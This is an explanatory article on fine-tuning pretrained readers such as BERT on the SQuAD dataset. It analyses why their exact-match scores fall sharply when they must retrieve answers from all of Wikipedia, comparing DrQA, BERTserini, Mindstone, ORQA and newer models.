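# Fine-tuning language models on SQuAD and answering questions from a large corpus

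## What are SQuAD, a fine-tuned reader and open-corpus answering?

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Researchers at Stanford University published it in 2016 to train and test programs that read. Each question comes with one paragraph, and the program has to mark the words in it that answer the question. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has already learned a good deal about English from raw text. By late 2018, one such model had exceeded the human score on SQuAD after fine-tuning, a short further round of training on SQuAD's examples. A model that takes a question and a passage of text and returns an answer is called a reader.

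People with a question seldom have the paragraph that answers it, so in open-corpus answering the program gets only the question and a large collection, such as all of Wikipedia, and has to find the relevant text as well as read it. Researchers usually call this open-domain question answering, and Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini*, trace its modern form to the Text Retrieval Conferences of the late 1990s. SQuAD gave the field many examples for training readers, so an obvious plan was to fine-tune a reader on SQuAD and put a search engine in front of it. The reader's skill carried over only in part. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cite a fall from above 80% exactly right answers to below 40%.

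### The making of SQuAD

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They removed images, figures, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. They were paid $9 an hour and advised to spend four minutes on each paragraph. They were asked to write the questions in their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. This produced 107,785 questions.

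For one paragraph about precipitation, a worker asked where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and highlighted "within a cloud" as the answer. A run of consecutive words like this is called a span. About a third of the answers are proper names, nearly another third are common noun phrases such as "property damage", and a fifth are dates and other numbers.

The Stanford group split the data by article, so no test article appears in the training set. For version 1.1, the release that most later work uses, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) lists 442 articles with 87,599 questions for training, 48 articles with 10,570 questions for development, and 46 articles with 9,533 questions for a test set that only the dataset's creators hold. The total of 107,702 questions is slightly below the 2016 count, which was for version 1.0. Every development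 and test question has at least two extra answers from other workers, and a program gets credit for matching any of the reference answers.

The worker who wrote each question also marked its answer in the paragraph, so the paragraph should contain the answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, treat this guarantee as part of the task's definition. There are possible exceptions, since for 2.6% of the development and test questions at least one of the extra workers found no answer in the paragraph to mark. Models can still rely on the guarantee, and Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang argue that they do, because they need only pick the span that looks most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. SQuAD 2.0, their later version of the dataset, adds questions that the paragraph does not answer.

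### What pretraining provides

BERT, a language model from Google, was the usual starting point for readers from late 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labelling. In one, the training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) at random and blanks out most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the text on both sides. In the other, the network gets two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source.

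This training teaches the network to represent text as vectors, but not to answer questions. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on everything around it. The word "cloud" gets different vectors in a sentence about rain and a sentence about data storage. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two published sizes, each vector has 768 numbers and the network has 110 million adjustable parameters.

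Devlin and colleagues measured what the two exercises contribute by leaving them out. Fine-tuned on SQuAD, the full BERT-Base reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap, worked through below) of 88.5 on the development questions. Without the exercise on pairs of texts, it reached 87.9. When they also restricted the network to the text on the left of each token, the score fell to 77.8. This large drop seems right, because the reader has to decide where an answer starts and stops, and the words after a token matter as much for that as the words before it.

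### Fine-tuning a reader, step by step

BERT's input is a single sequence made up of a marker token, the question, a separator token and the paragraph. Each token also gets a learned vector that indicates whether it belongs to the question or the paragraph. BERT then computes a vector for each token from all the tokens in the sequence, so the vectors for the paragraph's tokens depend on the question.

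Fine-tuning adds very little on top. It introduces one new vector S for starts and one new vector E for ends, each as long as a token vector, which in BERT-Base comes to 1,536 new numbers beside the existing 110 million. The start score of token *i* is the dot product of its vector Tᵢ with S: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The end score is the dot product with E. A softmax then turns the start scores into probabilities that sum to one over the paragraph:

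P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

The same formula with E in place of S gives the end probabilities. During training the correct start and end are known, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities. Each training step adjusts all the network's parameters, including the pretrained ones, to reduce this loss. Devlin and colleagues went through the training questions three times in batches of 32. Training takes about half an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for neural networks.

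To answer a new question, the reader scores every span of one or more tokens in the passage by adding the start score of the span's first token to the end score of its last token. It then returns the span with the highest sum. A reader that can only select text from the passage is called an extractive reader.

This example uses the question about droplets and ice crystals, with invented scores and a passage of only five words to keep the arithmetic short.

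| Token | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 |
| crystals | 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 |
| within | 3 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.02 |
| a | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| cloud | 2 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.91 |

The span from "within" to "cloud" scores 3 + 4 = 7. The next-highest span is "cloud" alone, with 2 + 4 = 6, so the reader returns "within a cloud", which is correct. If this were a training example, the loss would be −ln 0.62 − ln 0.91, or about 0.57, and the next step would raise the start score of "within" and lower those of the other four words. If "cloud" had a start score of 4 instead of 2, the one-word span would score 8 and the reader would return "cloud".

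### Exact match and F1

"Cloud" is a reasonable answer, and SQuAD's two scores treat it differently. Both first convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so the reference answer becomes "within cloud".

Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are then identical to a reference answer, so "Cloud" scores 0. F1 gives partial credit by comparing the two answers as bags of words, ignoring word order. For "Cloud", precision is 1 because every predicted word is in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because only one of the two reference words is in the prediction. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 on a scale of 100. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The reported figure is the average over all questions.

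People lose marks in the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others' and got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test questions. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which also has an F1 of 67. On version 1.1 the official human figures are 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. BERT's best entry, seven copies of the larger model with some extra training on trivia questions, reached 87.4 and 93.2. The comparison somewhat favours BERT, because the human figure comes from a single person per question. When Rajpurkar's group later took majority votes over several people, they noted that the older figure was probably too low. For open-corpus work, the more useful baseline is plain BERT-Base with no extra data, which scored 80.8 EM and 88.5 F1 on the development questions.

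### Search first, then read

Running a reader over all of Wikipedia for each question is impractical. In Yang and colleagues' system, BERT took about 0.18 seconds of GPU time to read ten paragraphs for a question. Their copy of Wikipedia has 29.5 million paragraphs, so reading all of it at that rate would take roughly six days per question.

Nearly all systems of this period have two parts. A retriever searches the collection and selects a small number of passages, and a reader looks for the answer only in those. A passage is whatever unit of text the reader receives, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a window of fixed length. In some systems, the retriever fetches whole articles and the reader takes them in smaller pieces. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, revived this old two-part design with DrQA. Its retriever picks five articles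 by matching words and pairs of adjacent words. Its reader, a pre-BERT neural network trained on SQuAD, goes through the articles paragraph by paragraph. Yang and colleagues kept the design but used BERT as the reader.

Their retriever ranks text with BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s that is still the baseline for search. BM25 ignores word order. Each question word that occurs in a passage adds to the passage's score, and rare words add more, so "graupel" adds a lot while "the", which occurs almost everywhere, adds almost nothing. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, with the formula's main constant set to 1, a word contributes half of its maximum if it occurs once, two thirds if it occurs twice, and three quarters if it occurs three times. The same count adds less in a longer passage, because a long text will contain some of the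 question's words by chance.

The formula doesn't account for meaning, so it can miss a useful passage that uses different words from the question. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage says "villain". They instead use a dense retriever, which turns questions and passages into vectors with two BERT networks and looks for passages whose vectors have a high dot product with the question's.

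Retrieval recall measures the retriever by itself, as the percentage of questions for which a reference answer string appears in the retrieved text. (The recall inside F1 is a different quantity, computed over the words of one answer.) It limits how many questions an extractive reader can answer correctly, since the reader can only mark words that the retriever fetched. It can overstate how many questions are answerable, because the string may appear in an unrelated passage. For example, one SQuAD question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire contained in the 17th century, and the answer is 32. Any retrieved passage containing the number 32 counts as a success, whatever the passage is about.

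A generative reader writes its answer one token at a time instead of marking a span, so the answer need not occur in any passage (*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval*, 2022). The best-known early design is Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave (2020) built on the pretrained model T5 in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. One part of the network encodes each of up to 100 passages separately, together with the question. A second part then writes the answer using all the encoded passages at once. The training loss is again a negative log-probability, now summed over the tokens of the answer. Today's chatbots with a search tool are also generative readers, and this arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The August 2026 draft of the standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* by Jurafsky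 and Martin (2026), covers it in the same chapter as information retrieval.

### Open-SQuAD

Chen and colleagues tested DrQA on SQuAD because its questions have known answers in Wikipedia. They used the 10,570 development questions, since the test set is hidden, and withheld the paragraphs. They gave the system each question and the text of the 5,075,182 articles in English Wikipedia as of 21 December 2016, without lists and figures. An answer counts as correct if it matches one of SQuAD's reference answers, wherever in Wikipedia the system found it. This test is called Open-SQuAD, or "SQuAD Open" in some papers.

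Later groups did not all use the same copy of Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues kept the 2016 text, as did Izacard and Grave for SQuAD. Karpukhin and colleagues searched a copy from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Two Open-SQuAD scores may therefore come from slightly different tests.

The questions are the same as in ordinary SQuAD, but a reader trained on SQuAD's training set now works without three things that the SQuAD format provided.

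In open-corpus answering, a passage is not guaranteed to contain the answer. The retriever may miss the right text, and even when it finds it, many of the other passages it returns will have no answer in them. The span-scoring method above cannot decline to answer, because the softmax spreads all its probability over the passage's tokens and some span always has the highest score.

Open-corpus answering also doesn't give the reader a single passage. With 100 paragraphs, the reader produces a best span for each, and the system has to choose among them. The training described above doesn't involve this choice, because it only compares spans within the same paragraph.

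Finally, the reader is no longer given the passage that the question was written about. The SQuAD question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" made sense to a worker looking at a paragraph about one particular faculty, but without that paragraph, the question doesn't identify the faculty. Even when a question is self-contained, the retriever may return another article that states the fact in different words or gives a figure for a different year.

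## How well does a reader trained on single paragraphs answer from all of Wikipedia?

The first clear answers came from tests of DrQA by Chen and colleagues in 2017 and BERTserini by Yang and colleagues in 2019. Both groups used Open-SQuAD with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia. DrQA got 27.1% of the questions exactly right, and BERTserini got 38.6%. When given the right paragraph, the two kinds of reader score 69.5% and 80.8%, so each system scored less than half as high as its reader does alone.

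### How DrQA searches and reads

DrQA's retriever gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a TF-IDF weight, which rises with how often the term occurs in the text and falls with how many articles contain it. The retriever returns the five articles whose weights best match the question's. Including word pairs preserves a little of the word order. Wikipedia has too many distinct pairs to track one by one, so a hash function sorts them into 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) numbered bins.

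A reference answer appeared somewhere in the five articles for 77.8% of the questions. The figure was 76.1% with single words only and 62.7% with Wikipedia's own search engine. Chen and colleagues also tried BM25, which did worse than their method at finding articles.

The reader is a recurrent neural network, which processes text one token at a time while keeping a running summary. It has three layers and reads each paragraph in both directions. Only its word vectors are pretrained, on a very large crawl of the web. Unlike in BERT, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The network also receives hand-made features for each token in the paragraph: its part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, how frequent it is, and whether the same word occurs in the question. The last feature is a weighted average of the question's word vectors, with more weight on the words most similar to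 the token, so that "car" in the paragraph can match "vehicle" in the question.

A separate network condenses the question into a single vector q. The reader compares q with the vector pᵢ of each paragraph token through a learned matrix W:

P(start = i) ∝ exp(pᵢ W q)

The reader computes the end scores with a different matrix. Within a paragraph, it picks the start and end whose scores have the highest product, provided the end comes at most 15 tokens after the start. To choose among paragraphs, DrQA skips the division that would turn the exponential scores into probabilities, and returns the span with the highest product anywhere in the five articles. It does not use the retriever's scores to make this choice.

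This reader relies heavily on matching words in the paragraph to words in the question. When Chen's group removed the flags for words shared with the question, F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell only from 78.8 to 77.3. Removing the blended question-word vectors instead had the same effect. Removing both lowered F1 to 59.4, so either feature can largely make up for the loss of the other.

### From the right paragraph to all of Wikipedia

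Chen and colleagues report three EM scores on SQuAD's development questions, and the differences between them help to separate the causes of the fall.

| Text given to DrQA | EM | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The right paragraph | 69.5 | |
| The right article | 49.4 | −20.1 |
| All of Wikipedia | 27.1 | −22.3 |

When DrQA is given the right article, it doesn't have to search for it. The answer is as certain to be in the text as it is in SQuAD, and a vague phrase such as "the faculty" usually makes sense again, because the article is about one university. But SQuAD has about 43 paragraphs per article, so DrQA has to choose among about 43 candidate answers, where before it had only one. Having to choose lowers its score by 20.1 points.

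Chen's group attributed this to false positives from "highly topical sentences". This explanation fits the experiment with the word-matching clues. For example, many paragraphs in an article on the Ottoman Empire mention the empire, its provinces and a century, and several of them contain numbers. Text that draws the reader towards a wrong answer without answering the question is called a distractor.

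Some of the loss was avoidable. In *Weaver*, Raison, Mazaré and colleagues (2018) gave DrQA's reader different pretrained word vectors and had it read the article as one continuous text instead of paragraph by paragraph. Given the right article, the reader then scored 59.1 instead of 49.4, although it was still trained on single paragraphs. They did not test the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

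The further fall from 49.4 to 27.1 has several causes. The retriever misses the answer string altogether for 22.2% of the questions. If this were the only new difficulty, and the missed questions were as hard as the rest, DrQA would score 0.778 × 49.4, or about 38.4. By this rough estimate, the misses account for about 11 of the 22.3 points lost, leaving about 11 unexplained.

Part of the remainder must come from reading. DrQA now reads five articles, most of them the wrong ones, and some contain the answer string only by coincidence. Chen's group also attribute a large part of the drop to the questions, which crowdworkers wrote while looking at a single paragraph, but they did not measure this effect.

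The reader also differed slightly between tests. The runs on all of Wikipedia used a simpler version without parts of speech, name labels or dictionary forms, because these features hadn't helped there. On single paragraphs, removing most of them lowers F1 by only 0.8, so the change can explain very little of the 42-point fall.

### BERTserini and the size of a passage

Yang and colleagues replaced both the retriever and the reader. Their retriever is Anserini, an open-source search toolkit, which ranks text by BM25 with default settings. Their reader is BERT-Base, fine-tuned only on SQuAD's training set. They don't report its score on ordinary SQuAD, which may differ a little from the published 80.8 EM because they used a slightly lower learning rate than BERT's developers.

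They also changed how the system chooses among passages. They removed the final softmax, which works on one passage at a time, and kept the raw span scores. They then mixed these with the retriever's scores:

S = (1 − μ) · S_retriever + μ · S_reader

The weight μ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the system takes its answer from whichever paragraph BM25 ranks highest, and at 1 it ignores the ranking. In an invented example, BM25 scores paragraph A at 14 and paragraph B at 10, while the reader scores its best span in A at 6 and in B at 12. With μ = 0.5, A gets 10 and B gets 11, so the answer comes from B. With μ = 0.2, A gets 12.4 and B gets 10.4, so it comes from A.

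Yang's group tried values of μ in steps of 0.1 on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's training set and chose 0.5 for paragraphs. Because the search and reader scores are on different scales, equal weights don't necessarily give them equal influence. The reader had presumably also trained on those 1,000 questions, which could make its scores look more reliable than they are on new ones. Mixing in the search score is a workaround, since the reader wasn't trained to produce raw scores that are comparable between passages.

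In the main experiment, Yang's group had the retriever search and return whole articles, paragraphs or single sentences. Wikipedia has 79.5 million sentences, with an average of 2.7 per paragraph and 5.8 paragraphs per article. To keep the amount of text roughly equal, they compared 5 articles, 29 paragraphs and 78 sentences. They also tried 100 paragraphs.

The last column below shows EM divided by retrieval recall, which gives the reader's success rate on questions whose retrieved text contained a reference answer. It includes DrQA's ratio for comparison.

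| System and retrieved text | Retrieval recall | EM | EM ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA, 5 articles | 77.8 | 27.1 | 35% |
| BERTserini, 5 articles | 63.1 | 19.1 | 30% |
| BERTserini, 78 sentences | 67.5 | 34.0 | 50% |
| BERTserini, 29 paragraphs | 75.0 | 36.6 | 49% |
| BERTserini, 100 paragraphs | 85.8 | 38.6 | 45% |

Retrieving paragraphs instead of articles nearly doubled the score, from 19.1 to 36.6, with the same reader and search formula. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score for articles to their length, because long articles contain many irrelevant sentences that act as distractors. That is probably right, and the arithmetic suggests two additions.

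The amounts of text were equal only for articles of average length, which is 5.8 paragraphs. SQuAD's articles have about 43 paragraphs each, so whenever the retriever found the article that a question was written about, the reader probably had many more than 29 paragraphs to search. The search score is also less useful when the retriever returns whole articles. BM25 scores the article as a whole, so all its paragraphs get the same score, and only the reader's score can separate them. When it retrieves single paragraphs, each has its own BM25 score.

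The paper attributes the lower EM with sentences to the reader often lacking the context it needs in a single sentence. The success rates don't support this very well. When the retrieved text contained the answer string, the reader succeeded on 50% of the questions with sentences and 49% with paragraphs. Recall was also lower with sentences, 67.5 against 75.0, so it seems more likely that the missing context hurt the search. If a sentence calls its subject "he" or "the empire", BM25 has no name to match, even if the previous sentence gives it. This comparison isn't conclusive, however, because an answer string is less likely to appear by coincidence in a retrieved sentence than in a retrieved paragraph, which would raise the success rate for sentences.

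Retrieving 100 paragraphs instead of 29 brought in the answer string for another 10.8% of the questions (about 1,140), but the share answered correctly rose by only 2.0 percentage points (about 210 questions). Yang's group found that the score hardly rose after about ten paragraphs. They retrieved only ten for the chatbot they built on the system, because reading more took longer and gained little.

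### Missing text, missed answers and wrong choices

BERTserini answers about 39 of every 100 questions correctly when it retrieves 100 paragraphs per question. For another 14, no retrieved paragraph contains a reference answer. For the remaining 47, at least one retrieved paragraph contains a reference answer string, but the system returns something else.

Yang and colleagues divided these 47 using a more lenient score, which counts a question as correct if the reader's best span in any retrieved paragraph matches a reference answer. If the reader marked a correct answer in none of the retrieved paragraphs, it made an extraction error. If it marked a correct answer in one paragraph but gave a higher score to a span from another, it made a choice error. The researchers judged choice errors to be the largest group, which would mean at least 24 of the 47. They also concluded that retrieval did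 not appear to be the bottleneck, since it succeeded on about 86% of the questions.

BERTserini's retrieved text contained the answer string for 85.8% of questions. If BERT-Base had kept its ordinary success rate of 80.8% on those questions, BERTserini would have scored about 69 (0.858 × 80.8). By this estimate, missing text accounts for about 12 points of the fall from 80.8 to 38.6, and failures on questions where the string was present account for the other 30 or so.

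Both calculations depend on what counts as a retrieval success. The usual definition is generous, and the lenient score has the same weakness. The reader has to mark something in every paragraph, and for a "how many" question it will usually mark a number. With a hundred paragraphs, one of those numbers may well match the reference answer by chance. The error then looks like a failure to choose the right answer, even though the system never retrieved a paragraph that answered the question.

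In *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline*, Semnani and Pandey (2020) defined a hit more strictly. When testing their system, Mindstone, they counted a retrieved paragraph only if it was the one the crowdworker had read when writing the question. Their copy of Wikipedia differed slightly from SQuAD's text, so they accepted any paragraph whose similarity to the original was above a set level. They then plotted two curves against N: the percentage of questions with the original paragraph among the top N, and the percentage with an exactly correct answer among the top N answers. The curves were almost identical. They concluded that the reader was not the bottleneck and that further work should go into search and ranking.

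Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about retrieval, but the two groups mostly disagree about what counts as a retrieval failure. Suppose the retrieved text contains "32" but not the paragraph about the Ottoman provinces. Yang's group would blame the reader or the choice among candidates, while Semnani and Pandey would blame the search. Their stricter definition can be too strict, because another paragraph may state the same fact and support the answer. Matching curves also don't prove that the reader was nearly always right when it had the original paragraph. It could have failed on some of those questions and correctly answered about as many others from different paragraphs.

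Mindstone's main result does support Yang's view that the choice among passages was a weak point. Semnani and Pandey added a ranker between the retriever and the reader. The ranker is another BERT-Base model, trained to judge whether a paragraph contains an answer to the question. They trained it first on MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset from Microsoft, and then on examples made from SQuAD. The ranker rescores the 100 paragraphs that BM25 returns, and the system averages its score with those of the retriever and the reader to get the final score.

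With a BERT-Base reader trained only on SQuAD, like BERTserini's, Mindstone scored 53.9 EM, 15.3 points above BERTserini's 38.6. A BERT-Large reader raised Mindstone's score to 58.1. The ranker may not account for all of the 15.3 points, because the systems also differed in smaller ways, such as the article title that Semnani and Pandey put in front of each paragraph. The gain is still large for a system with the same kind of reader and the same search formula. BERTserini's reader could evidently have answered many more questions if its paragraphs had been better chosen.

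### Is fine-tuning on SQuAD "sufficient"?

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD is "sufficient to achieve high accuracy in identifying answer spans". They repeat the claim on the page for their code release, *BERTserini*, and specify that it holds in the open-domain setting.

The claim of "high accuracy" is hard to accept if it means a high score in absolute terms. BERTserini got 61% of questions wrong by SQuAD's scoring, and its EM was 42 points below the same model's on single paragraphs. Yang's group point out that some answers counted as wrong may be acceptable, for example when the right answer has changed over time, but they had not yet checked a sample by hand, so they did not know how many.

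A more charitable reading is that a SQuAD-trained BERT is enough to beat earlier systems without any training on open-corpus examples. BERTserini beat every earlier system in the paper's table. It scored 11.5 points higher than DrQA, which was also trained on SQuAD alone. It was only 3.9 points ahead of the strongest earlier system, which scored 34.7 using a pre-BERT reader that works from a few selected sentences.

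The comparison with DrQA can't show how much of the gain came from BERT, because Yang's group changed the search formula, the unit of text and the rule for choosing among candidates as well as the reader. Their run with five articles gives the best evidence, since it most closely matches DrQA's set-up. In that run, BERTserini scored 19.1, which is 8 points below DrQA, even though its reader is 11 points better on single paragraphs.

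Weaker search explains some of BERTserini's shortfall against DrQA, since BM25 found the answer string for 63.1% of the questions and DrQA's retriever found it for 77.8%. But BERTserini answered about 30% of the questions for which the string was found, so with DrQA's recall it would still have scored only about 23.5. Its reader was better than DrQA's on single paragraphs, but BERTserini beat DrQA only when its retriever returned pieces smaller than whole articles.

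In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) mainly studied a retriever that learns from questions and answers, but they also built a system similar to BERTserini to check their baseline. It uses BM25, a BERT-Base reader first trained on SQuAD, a weighted sum of the two scores, and the same 2016 Wikipedia. They divided the text into 12.1 million blocks of up to 288 tokens, without splitting sentences, and retrieved only five blocks per question. The system scored 34.7 EM, which happens to match the best earlier system in Yang's table.

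On average, one of these blocks holds as much text as 2.4 of BERTserini's paragraphs, so five blocks hold about as much as 12 paragraphs. That is less than half the text in BERTserini's 29-paragraph run, yet the score is only 1.9 points lower. With five articles, the same combination of BM25 and BERT had scored 15.6 points lower. The control confirms that Yang's result does not depend on the details of BERTserini, and that a SQuAD-trained BERT answers much better from a few short passages than from whole articles. It also fits Yang's finding that the score hardly rises after ten paragraphs.

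The control doesn't test SQuAD fine-tuning alone, though. Lee and colleagues say that they "pre-train" the reader on SQuAD, which suggests that it then had the same further training on retrieved blocks as their other systems. They also report that a version trained only on SQuAD's questions and answer strings, without the paragraphs or the marked spans, scored 33.2. That run used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so its score is not strictly comparable with the control's. Still, the difference is only 1.5 points, which raises some doubt about how much the marked paragraphs contribute when a reader also trains on retrieved text.

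Neither experiment isolates the value of pretraining. That would require running DrQA's older reader on BERTserini's paragraphs, and none of these papers reports that result. Work by Raison and colleagues, which Yang's table leaves out, allows a less direct comparison. Ten months before BERTserini, they kept DrQA's retriever and improved only the reading. Trained on SQuAD alone, their upgraded version of DrQA's reader scored 39.5 on Open-SQuAD, and their own recurrent reader, Weaver, scored 42.3. Both scores are higher than BERTserini's 38.6, although neither system contains BERT.

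Weaver is the weaker reader on ordinary SQuAD, with 74.1 EM to BERT-Base's 80.8. Raison's group gave it an advantage by training it on whole articles, so it had been trained to choose among paragraphs before it was tested on Wikipedia. It also benefited from more text, improving up to 25 articles, while DrQA's score peaked at 10. SQuAD's examples were enough to train a competitive system in 2018, but how a reader was trained on them mattered at least as much as the pretrained model, so the abstract's claim is too strong.

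### Newer models on the same questions

Some research groups still use SQuAD's questions with all of Wikipedia, mostly to study when a language model should search. The models they use are small or medium-sized and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we can't tell from their scores how well a frontier model would do.

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-Base. They took 500 of the questions, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25, and had the model write its answers. It scored 25.2 EM with the retrieved text and 15.6 from memory alone. This is lower than BERTserini's 38.6, but the comparison is unfair to Llama in at least one respect. Llama was not fine-tuned on SQuAD, so it had not learned which words SQuAD's annotators include in an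 answer and which they leave out, and under EM an answer with a superfluous word scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. When they counted any answer that contained the reference answer as correct, the score with retrieval rose to 31.2.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, used this looser measure throughout, again with 500 questions and BM25. They tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 28.8 with a single ordinary search and 38.2 when it could decide whether to search, write its own queries and search up to five times. The smaller Llama model's score fell from 30.1 with an ordinary search to 15.7 when it directed its own. In a separate run with self-directed search, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 17.0.

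## How much of the shortfall comes from SQuAD's questions and scoring?

BERT-Base gets 80.8% of SQuAD's development questions exactly right when it has the paragraph. BERTserini, with the same kind of reader, gets 38.6% when it has to search all of Wikipedia. Some of this 42-point gap comes from SQuAD's questions and scoring. About a third of the questions don't make sense without their paragraphs, which probably accounts for 8 to 26 points. Strict scoring accounts for perhaps only 3 points, because it lowers both scores. But SQuAD's questions also help BERTserini by repeating words from their paragraphs, which makes those paragraphs easier to find with a word-matching search.

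### Questions that need their paragraph

For *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) sorted 500 random questions from SQuAD's training set by how much context a person would need to understand them.

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.4% | "Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806?" |
| The article's title | 22.6% | "What individual is the school named after?" (from "Harvard University") |
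| The paragraph | 10.0% | "What was the first step in the reforms?" |

The Harvard and reforms examples are theirs, and the Warsaw question comes from elsewhere in SQuAD. Many questions need the title because workers often asked about the article's subject and had no reason to repeat its name. The 67.4% figure comes from a sample of 500, so it could be off by about four points in either direction.

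In Open-SQuAD, the system gets neither the title nor the paragraph. If BERT-Base kept its usual success rate on the self-contained questions and failed on all the others, it would score 0.674 × 80.8, or about 54.5, a loss of 26 points even without search errors. The true loss is almost certainly smaller, because Mindstone scored 53.9 with a BERT-Base reader. Under this assumption, it would have made almost no search or choice errors on the self-contained questions.

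Mindstone more likely answered some of the incomplete questions. For the question about the Shakespeare scholar, BM25 can still look for paragraphs that contain "Shakespeare", "scholar" and "faculty", and the worker may well have taken all three words from the text. If systems fail only on the tenth of questions that need their paragraph, their scores drop by about 8 points.

Giving the reader the right article avoids most of this problem, since only 10% of the questions remain unclear. DrQA still fell from 69.5 to 49.4 on that test, and losing a tenth of the questions would explain only 7 of those 20 points. Clark and Gardner trained a different reader so that its scores would be comparable between paragraphs. It scored 71.2 EM with the right paragraph and 64.1 when it had to choose among 15 paragraphs from the right article. Losing a tenth of the questions would also have lowered its score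 to about 64, so the unclear questions could explain nearly all of its drop. The close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of DrQA's loss on this test was avoidable.

Changes to Wikipedia may also lower scores. When Clark and Gardner switched from SQuAD's own paragraphs to the copies of the same articles that Chen's group had used, their reader's score fell from 64.1 to 59.1. Editors had changed some of the articles since the workers wrote their questions, so some answers may have disappeared. The copies also included paragraphs that SQuAD's creators had filtered out, which gave the reader more chances to choose a wrong answer. Open-SQuAD has both problems, but this experiment doesn't measure their effects separately.

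### Questions that repeat the paragraph's words

SQuAD's workers were told to write questions in their own words, but they had the paragraph in front of them as they wrote. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021) measures the overlap between question and paragraph as the share of the question's tokens, including common words and punctuation, that also occur in the paragraph.

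One of their examples is a paragraph about using iPods for staff training. The question "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" has an overlap of 5/8 (0.62), while "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" has an overlap of only 4/14 (0.29). The answer to the second question is "business", but BERT-Base answered "entertainment".

Shinoda and colleagues split questions into those with an overlap above 0.3 and the rest. On their development questions, BERT-Base scored 80.7 EM on the high-overlap group and 72.3 on the low-overlap one. The difference was smaller on their test questions, where it scored 73.2 and 70.9. Their overall scores imply that the low-overlap group contains only about 5% of the development questions and 7% of the test questions, so SQuAD seldom tests whether a reader can answer without relying on shared words.

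Overlap should matter even more for search, because BM25 relies only on matching words. The best-known evidence comes from ORQA, a system with a learned retriever that Lee and colleagues built in 2019. Its dense retriever represents each block of Wikipedia with only 128 numbers. They first trained the retriever to match a sentence with the text around it, and nine times out of ten they deleted the sentence from that text so that the retriever could not rely on finding the same words there. They then trained the retriever and a BERT reader together on questions and answer strings, and compared this system with BM25 paired with the same type of reader.

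They did this for five question sets. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and annotators later looked up the answers in Wikipedia. WebQuestions comes from Google's search suggestions, CuratedTREC largely from the logs of older search engines, and TriviaQA from trivia collections on the web. The last two columns give EM on the test questions.

| Question set | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the passage | BM25 + BERT | ORQA |
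|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTREC | No | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | No | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

ORQA beat BM25 by 7 to 19 points on the datasets whose question writers were looking for information, and did worse than BM25 on the two whose writers already knew the answer. Lee's group concluded that people who know the answer put hints into their questions, which turns the task into ordinary keyword search. ORQA represents each block of text as a vector of 128 numbers, which can't record every word as precisely as BM25 does.

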